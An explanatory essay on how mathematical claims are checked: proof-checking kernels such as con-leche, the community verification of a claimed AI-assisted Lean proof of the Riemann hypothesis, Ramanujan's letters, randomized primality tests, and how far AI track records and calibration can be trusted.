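The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. The type `Nat` becomes the set of whole numbers, and 3 becomes a member of it. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so the theorem implies that con-leche never accepts one.

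This excludes the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case, even if no one has thought to test for it. Con-leche is also fast. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, with fewer computer instructions than the official kernel needs. In the Lean Kernel Arena, it gives no verdict on 6 of 150 valid proofs, which is inconvenient but cannot make a false theorem pass.

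Con-leche's guarantee covers its source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, and a bug in Lean's compiler could make that version give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method of checking, using Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a reader can run both kernels and compare their answers. An error in the theorem that Breitner and Claude proved about con-leche would affect both kernels, for example if its formal statement did not mean what they intended.

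Carneiro is also working on a proof for lean4lean. The proof had not reached the part with the Collatz bug, but de Moura points out that Carneiro could not have completed the proof for that part without exposing the bug.

### What Gödel's theorem implies

The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. The model follows earlier work by Carneiro, which used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus axioms for some very large infinite sets.

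Lean needs the large sets because types have types too. `Nat` has the type `Type`, `Type` has the type `Type 1`, and so on without end. The model represents each level as a set so large that building new types from its members in the usual ways never leads outside it. The sizes of such sets are called inaccessible cardinals, and ZFC alone cannot prove that any exist. Carneiro showed that an earlier version of Lean's logic is consistent if, for every whole number n, ZFC is consistent with the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. That proof does not cover some newer features of Lean, which is one reason con-leche needed a new one.

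This kind of result is called a relative consistency proof. Logicians have also proved that if that set theory contained a contradiction, the core of Lean's logic would too. Assuming that the set theory is consistent is therefore no stronger than necessary.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so unless it is inconsistent, nobody can prove it consistent in Lean using only the three standard axioms. In 2006, John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove that its logic is consistent with the axiom of infinity removed. To prove the whole logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that supplied a larger infinite set.

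Gödel's theorem gives no reason to suspect that Lean is inconsistent. Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program follows the rules of a logic correctly, so it has no bearing on the Collatz bug, which was a failure to follow the rules.

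Logics sometimes turn out to be inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege with a contradiction in the system that Frege had designed as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Lean avoids that contradiction by arranging its types in an endless series of levels. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and algebraic geometers have assumed sets as large as Lean's since the 1960s. If the axioms for the largest sets turned out to be inconsistent, most theorems would probably survive, because their proofs could be rewritten to use much weaker assumptions.

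### Where the regress of trust stops

A sceptic can keep asking what checks the checker. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that kernel had bugs last summer. Other kernels can check the same proof, but a compiler built each of them, and another compiler built that compiler.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described an attack that exploits this chain in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can spot this. So the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling the altered version once, the attacker deletes the alterations from the source. The source now shows no sign of the attack, but every new compiler built with the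 altered one still contains both alterations. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from code they did not write.

Someone could in principle do the same to a proof checker by altering a compiler so that con-leche accepted one particular false theorem. The proof about con-leche would still be valid, because it concerns the source code.

Ordinary bugs are more likely than a plot like this. *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression program written in Lean. The program comes with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests. It found no error in what the proof covered, but it found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. It also found a crash in a part of the program that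 the proofs did not cover.

Processors make mistakes too. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed inconsistent results in a calculation about prime numbers. He traced them to Intel's Pentium chip, which divided certain numbers wrongly, a fault that no proof about a program's source code would have revealed.

One way to shorten the chain is to extend the proof further down. Candle, a version of HOL Light presented in 2022, has been proved sound down to the machine code the processor runs. Another way is to compare separate chains. David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s how to detect Thompson's trap with a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles that source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap and the process is repeatable, the final program should match it exactly. A trap would show up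 as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same trap. Con-leche and con-ron allow a similar comparison for proof checkers, and people can run them on different kinds of processor in different places.

Checking each checker with another never gives certainty, but eventually further doubt has little practical effect. If con-leche, con-ron and an independently written kernel such as nanoda all accept the same export on different machines, a false theorem could get through only if something went wrong in all of them, or if the set theory were inconsistent. Human referees have the same problem, since they have no proof that their own memory and reasoning are sound. After those checks, rereading the formal statement is probably a better use of an hour than running another kernel.

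## What was checked in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a minute to read, but judging it requires some background. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study prime numbers. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

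For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is about 1.645. Riemann also allowed s to be a complex number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The sum approaches a finite value only if the real part is greater than 1. But there is exactly one way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except s = 1 while keeping it differentiable.

A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The extended function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial because they are easy to find. Every other zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. One such zero is about 1/2 + 14.13i.

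The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, Lowell Schoenfeld's 1976 theorem limits the error at a trillion to about 1.1 million. The theorem gives similar limits for numbers too large to check by counting.

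### Reading the formal statement

Mathlib states the hypothesis like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first part, `∀ (s : ℂ)`, means "for every complex number s". Three assumptions about s follow, and then the conclusion:

- `riemannZeta s = 0` assumes that s is a zero.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` assumes that s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other trivial zero. Without this, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.
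- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so Mathlib's value there is a junk value. If it were 0, the point s = 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part. It is actually about −0.98, so the condition changes nothing, but it saves readers from having to look that up.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion that the real part is one half. For natural numbers, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, but here it uses ordinary division because `s.re` is a real number.

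`riemannZeta` is the only part with a long definition. A reader can skip most of it, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the usual sum when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Together, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at s = 1.

In 2023, contributors to mathlib proved these two facts in *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* and added the formal statement of the hypothesis "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the larger project that followed. The statement was public three years before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have written it to suit what they could prove.

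### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts, but no paper. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code has almost no comments.

In the note, Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simpler way to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov needed to show that a curve does not have too many points. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point, as (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, the curve has at most 10 points.

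Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a setting where one might exist, and that Claude then proposed building it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. TheZvi quotes Alpöge as expecting this idea to astonish mathematicians.

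The note's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real part of every zero is at least some fixed distance from 1. It ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge admitting that he was publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions, as the main subject he had not mastered.

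A footnote in the note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November Alpöge said the footnote was a joke and apologized for the confusion. The joke did not affect the proof's validity, but it misled many people about how long a readable version would have to be. Alpöge also accepted criticism of the code, writing that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

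### The checks

Sutherland at MIT kept a public record of the checks, while volunteers in the Lean community ran their own. They first had to compile the archive, which took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Dozens of people reported that it compiled without errors and produced the same export of the proof terms. One of these builds ran on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that this build's export, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, matched the original exactly, so the result did not depend on anything hidden on one computer.

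The archive's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Volunteers searched the code for `sorry`, extra axioms and commands that bypass the kernel, and found none. They also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the proof were identical to the official ones. Without this check, someone could have changed the definition of `riemannZeta` in a private copy of Mathlib and proved a different theorem under the same name.

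The community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both found that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to the one in that file.

Several kernels then checked the proof. Lean's official kernel accepted each of the 175,187 files. So did lean4lean, although five files passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Three other kernels, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, accepted the complete export. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over 3. Using several kernels mattered because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had avoided those checks too.

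Another test gave evidence that the formal statement expresses the real Riemann hypothesis. In 1984 the French mathematician Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than 1.781 × n × log log n (with the constant rounded). For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality formally, and the result passed a complete Comparator run. Because the inequality does not mention the zeta function, it would still imply the real hypothesis, by Robin's theorem, even if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly.

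On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement, which IT之家 (2026) reproduces in full, answers each of Buzzard's four questions in the proof's favour. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, which seems to have been premature. According to Maier, the official kernel was still working through the full export on the morning of 22 November. The stricter "paranoid" run and the kernel stage of the Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also unfinished. The official kernel had already accepted every file separately, so a rejection would have been surprising. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported on 1 December that people had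 raised minor technical points but had not substantiated any serious error. It did not mention how the long runs had ended.

The outcome of those runs matters less now that a much shorter proof exists. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, for which Claude wrote all the code. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, and the other is meant to be short and has about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems. IT之家 reports that the proof passed Comparator, including its kernel stage, as well as nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. The short version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer, which lets many more people repeat the check.

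A volunteer project had already tried to shorten the original by deleting theorems that the final result does not use. This would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument accounts for 6.6% of the proof, while the rest builds the tools it needs. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the old boundaries between files, and repackaged it. Some parts needed new mathematics. When the short version came out, no mathematician had read it through either.

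### Which generalized versions were proved?

The other four theorems in Alpöge's archive are forms of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function's, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. A simple example is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The zeros of this function show how evenly primes are divided between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave 3. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover all the broader families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

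In the note, Alpöge expected to prove the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis" with more time. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to the Dedekind zeta functions of two kinds of number system. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, each meant to state a theorem from the literature. Someone still has to check that the axioms match those theorems, so this extension has weaker support than the five original theorems.

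### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another purported proof appeared, this one produced without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years, since the first year of a doctorate at Stanford. Brian Conrad, who supervised the doctorate, had been reading the manuscript and sending comments for months. They had planned to work on it for another year and show it to more specialists before announcing anything.

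Alpöge's announcement changed their plans. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Conrad told The Washington Post that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity needed AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on a blog and asked mathematicians to examine it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Masullo's warning that the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

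Conrad called the proof credible and said it had no major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of various AI models. Vakil gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy could work. The draft was also unfinished. On page 522, Masullo had left a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros, so Conrad may have been judging the overall strategy rather than the draft's completeness.

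On 29 November, Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, still described the draft as incomplete and said its logic had gaps. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through it. Nobody has established Masullo's result, but the reported problems do not show that his approach is hopeless. If correct, his result would prove more than Alpöge's, because it concerns Hecke L-functions, a larger family that includes Dirichlet L-functions.

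Masullo's draft is much easier to read than Alpöge's archive, which is partly why people found its problems so quickly. They could follow Masullo's plan and even name the page where a theorem was missing. The proof was incomplete even though its plan was clear. In Lean, the list of axioms would have revealed a gap like the one on page 522. The checks on Alpöge's archive ruled out such gaps without anyone having to understand the proof's plan.

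Masullo released a draft a year early and Alpöge released a finished formal proof, so this was hardly a fair contest between human and AI mathematics. A reader who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true should still rely on Alpöge's proof, but one looking for an idea to develop might learn more from Masullo's draft, even if its proof fails.

### Objections and replies

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was already 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof on the day of the announcement, before the checks were complete. Most criticism was about how Alpöge released it. Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just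 Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes both. It also quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer this at all.

Alpöge explained that he could not produce anything readable and did not want to attach a poor AI-written account to such an important problem. He promised to write a proper one and to give talks. The announcement also drew suspicion because it came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In the note, Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive, saying that he could not bear to wait any longer. Tao said the proof would take time to digest, but that there was at least a human author to consult. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said the announcement had "historic significance".

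Conrad's objection is about the convention that authors understand their own proofs, which Alpöge could meet only in part. Passing every check does not answer that objection. The release also left strangers to sort through code that its author later called garbage, without a licence allowing them to modify and republish it. Anthropic's researchers needed only five more days to produce a version with less than half a per cent of the lines, so a short delay would have made that work much easier.

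Delaying release for months or years to write a full explanation would be harder to justify. Masullo would have kept working without knowing that the problem he had spent 12 years on was partly solved, and other mathematicians could not have started looking for the ideas in the proof. Alpöge was at least open about what he did not understand. The best compromise would probably have been to release the short version with a clear warning that no explanation existed yet.

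The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Alpöge therefore cannot receive the prize before late 2028. The institute's prize for the Poincaré conjecture suggests that someone else could write the published account. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of that conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians published detailed versions, and in 2010 the institute awarded Perelman the prize, which he turned down.

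## What can be believed when there is no proof to check?

Anyone who doubted Alpöge's proof could download it and check it with a kernel. But in January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received pages of theorems without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an accounts clerk at the Madras Port Trust. Ramanujan wrote in the accompanying letter that he had no university education. *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Hardy's obituary of him, reprints many of the theorems.

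### Ramanujan's letters

Hardy replied on 8 February that he needed to see proofs of some of the results before he could judge them properly. According to MacTutor's *8th February*, he sorted the results into those already known or easy to derive, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important.

Hardy believed many of the theorems before he had proofs. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, gives the reasons, using 15 of the formulas as examples. He recognised a few of them, and proved two others himself with more trouble than he had expected. Three more defeated him completely, including this one:

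1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

Hardy decided that these three had to be true because, if they were false, "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered fraud, but thought that great mathematicians were more common than frauds with that much skill.

This argument works only if false formulas of this kind are harder to invent than true ones are to discover. That was plausible for a clerk in Madras, but an AI system can produce impressive-looking formulas by the thousand. Calculating both sides of the formula gives better evidence. Both sides of the one above come to 0.9981360446, and the two sides of a wrong formula would be unlikely to agree to ten decimal places by chance.

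Thirteen of the 15 formulas were right. One of the others was misleading about its own accuracy, and one was false. The false one concerns the series

1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) = 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …

Ramanujan gave an expression and claimed that it rounds to the coefficient of xⁿ in a certain power series. This holds for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the expression is about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the coefficient is 7,336. Hardy called the claim one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

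Ramanujan's claims about primes were less accurate. He wrote that he had an expression for the number of primes below a given number, with negligible error. The main part of the expression was right, but the error was much larger than he thought. Hardy explained in the obituary that Ramanujan's theory was what the theory of primes might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros, so Ramanujan had left out the main source of error.

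Hardy judged the mistakes about primes separately from the rest of the work. In a letter sent to Madras (*Hardy to Ramanujan*), he called the theory of primes "full of pitfalls" and said the result was wrong. He also wrote that he had no reason to doubt the work on continued fractions, which includes the formula with e^(−2π) above.

### Numerical evidence and its failures

Mathematicians with far more training than Ramanujan have been wrong about primes. In 1912 Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved that the standard estimate for the number of primes below a given number is too low infinitely often. Gauss and others had thought it was probably always too high, and as late as 1940 it had been too high everywhere anyone had checked. Later calculations suggest that it first becomes too low near 10³¹⁶, far beyond any direct count.

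In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any number from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have found no exception.

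Franz Mertens proposed a similar conjecture in 1897, after checking it by hand up to 10,000. It concerns the numbers up to n that are not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. Some of these have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number, and he conjectured that the sizes of the two groups differ by less than √n for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without identifying a value of n where it fails. Computers have since checked every n up to 10¹⁶ without finding one.

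All three patterns fail for a similar reason. Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a kind of wave to these counts. The waves mostly cancel, and an exception occurs only when many of them peak together, which rarely happens among numbers small enough to check.

For some conjectures, though, small cases are the most likely to fail. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, notes that people had checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. The number of ways to write an even number as such a sum tends to grow with the number, from one for 8 to at least 500 for the even numbers around 100,000. A counterexample would therefore be most likely among small numbers, which people have already checked, so a trillion confirmed cases are better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than for Mertens's.

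Checking more cases eventually adds little support. Paseau points out that confidence cannot rise above certainty, so even if each new case adds a little, nearly all the support comes from some initial stretch of cases. After that, a different kind of evidence helps more than another trillion cases.

### A test with a known chance of error

Nobody can say how likely Mertens's conjecture was to survive 10¹⁶ checks if it was false. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, does have a known limit on its chance of error. It tests whether an odd number n is prime:

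1. Write n − 1 as an odd number d multiplied by a power of 2.
2. Choose a number a below n at random and find the remainder when n divides aᵈ.
3. Square the remainder repeatedly, dividing by n each time, until the power of a would next reach n − 1.

If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, a is a "witness" that n is composite, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm it.

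For n = 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so each test needs only one remainder. Dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves 57, so 2 is a witness that 91, which is 7 × 13, is composite. But 10⁴⁵ leaves 90, so someone who tried only 10 would not learn that 91 is composite. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not.

Rabin proved that, for every odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible choices are witnesses. Such a number therefore has at most a 1/4ᵏ chance of passing k rounds with independent random choices. For ten rounds, that chance is less than one in a million.

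That is the chance that a composite number passes. To get the chance that a number that has passed is composite, we also need Bayes' rule and an estimate of how likely the number was to be composite before the test. Roughly 1 in 690 numbers with about 300 digits is prime. If someone picks such a number at random and it passes ten rounds, the odds that it is composite are at most about 1 to 1,500. After 50 rounds, they are less than 1 to 10²⁷.

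### Could such evidence replace a proof?

Mathematicians do not accept a passed Miller–Rabin test as proof that a number is prime, though they rely on numbers that pass it in encryption. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002) quotes computer scientist David Harel's ironic remark that probabilistic answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival".

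Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good reason, as far as knowledge is concerned, for this rule. Reliability does not justify it, because proofs are often no more reliable than other evidence. One can prove that a 30-digit number is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 up to its square root, which takes up to 10¹⁵ divisions. Fifty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test take roughly 10,000 multiplications, so there are far fewer chances for a slip, and the risk that unlucky random choices give a wrong answer is negligible. Readers also cannot always find the mistake in a faulty proof. Fallis describes two groups of topologists who had proved contradictory results, and nobody could find an error in either proof.

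Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepted these points but proposed another reason. A proof is transferable if an expert can be convinced by its steps alone, without trusting the person who wrote it. A report of a Miller–Rabin test does not meet this standard, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. A dishonest author could truthfully report that 91 passed for 9, 10, 12 and 16, and leave out all the numbers for which it failed.

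Jackson objected in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009) that readers can choose their own random numbers and run the test again. Readers already fill the gaps in a prose proof themselves, so it seems arbitrary to forbid them from rerunning a test. Fallis later argued in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability could not explain why mathematicians completely reject evidence from randomized tests.

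Jackson seems right about tests that are easy to repeat. Easwaran's requirement is more convincing when outsiders cannot repeat the test. If a laboratory reports that its unreleased model found a proof and that an internal grader accepted it, nobody else can run the model or the grader, so readers can judge the claim only by how often such reports have been right.

### What is a track record worth?

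Suppose an AI system has made 100 claims that people could check, and 95 of them were right. If it then makes a claim that nobody can check, that claim does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being right.

Suppose an AI system was right on 95 of 100 earlier claims. Even if the new claim resembled those in every way, the standard 95% confidence interval for the system's success rate would run from about 89% to 98%. A bigger problem is that the new claim may be harder. Perhaps 90 of the old claims were easy and the system got them all right, while the other 10 were hard and it got only 5 right. Its success rate on hard claims would then be 50%, and that is the relevant rate for a famous open problem.

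The company may also have removed mistakes before anyone saw them. Suppose the system made 150 checkable claims, of which 95 were right and 55 were wrong. The company's staff found 50 of the wrong ones and announced the remaining 100 claims, so its public record is 95% correct. The staff cannot filter claims they cannot check, so if those are no harder than the checkable ones, about 63% of them (95 in 150) will be right.

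An outsider who sees only "95 out of 100" cannot tell which of these stories is true. It would help to know how many claims the company discarded, who chose the ones it announced, and how the system did on problems like the new one. Ramanujan's record also has to be judged subject by subject, since his success with continued fractions was little evidence that his results on primes were right.

A record also needs claims specific enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI's September announcement of more than 100 solved problems gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the original claims are missing from the October papers. If OpenAI had listed the problems, its next announcement of this kind would be easier to judge.

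### How well does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A system with a short track record could compensate by giving an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Its estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are correct.

For the study *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, GPT-5.6 chose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, the researchers had 87 left:

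| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

If the model's stated chances of success had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 problems, but it solved 9. The model made these forecasts before it tried each problem, so they resemble a laboratory's statement that its model is close to a solution. They do not measure the model's confidence in a finished proof.

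On easier questions with known answers, models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found nearly all the models it tested both accurate and well calibrated in mathematics, though the questions were easy enough that a human tester got 88% of them right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models on trivia, reading and logic. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. If research mathematics follows the same pattern, models' stated confidence is least reliable for the results that outsiders find hardest to check.

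*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when they had given it themselves than when a user had. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it was their own. Someone who wants a model's opinion of its own result should probably present the result in a new conversation as somebody else's.

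### Testing a claim through its consequences

Ramanujan suggested a different kind of test in his second letter to Hardy. He knew that Hardy would find some of his methods absurd, since they gave 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … the value −1/12. He asked Hardy to "verify the results I give" and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that there might be some truth in the methods.

A correct consequence supports a claim more if it would have been surprising had the claim been false. Paseau adds that consequences count for more when they are varied, and when people discover them independently of the claim. A single false consequence refutes a claim, but even a very surprising correct one does not prove it. For example, Mertens's conjecture is false, although it implies the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians believe is true.

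In March 2021 the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a paper claiming to destroy RSA, a widely used encryption system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?* (Wayner, 2021) reports that mathematicians were still debating the theory a month later, but others had already posted large numbers as a challenge. Anyone who can break RSA can prove it by publishing the factors, without revealing the method. Nobody did, which was good evidence against a practical attack but weaker evidence against the theory, since a method can be correct and still be slow for the numbers people have tried.

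Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of testing into a general method in 1989. Their program checkers test a program's output on one input by running it on related inputs, without assuming that any of the outputs are correct. Suppose a program is meant to determine whether two networks, G and H, have the same pattern of connections.

If the program's answer is yes, the checker uses the program to match the points of G with those of H. It attaches a distinctive marker to one point of G and to each point of H in turn, and runs the program to find which marked version of H has the same shape as the marked G. It repeats this with new markers until every point has a partner, then confirms the whole matching directly. If the program's answer is no, the checker uses the scrambling test from interactive proofs, repeatedly running the program to test whether a scrambled copy of G or H has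 the same shape as G. If the original answer was wrong, the program can give the result the checker expects only by chance.

This check establishes the answer for these two networks even if the program has often been wrong. Unlike many interactive proofs, it requires the program to answer only the kind of question it claims to answer. But somebody has to find suitable related questions for each kind of problem, and nobody knows a set that would test a yes-or-no answer to an arbitrary conjecture.

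### The unpublished cryptographic discoveries

In late November 2026, people outside the AI companies had to judge a claim that came with neither a proof nor a clear statement. On 24 November, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had one or more bombshells for cryptography. He also mentioned rumours of a fast factoring method in a comment that he later struck through. Four days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), an app developer posted that he had heard rumours that a laboratory had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people.

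Musk's reply added very little evidence, because he and the others may all have heard the same rumour. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, TheZvi suspects that much of the early talk came from misreadings of Aaronson. The next day Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on a paper from Anthropic, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title. He had not added any random text to the title before computing the fingerprint, so anyone could check a guess against it, and by the following morning somebody had found the title.

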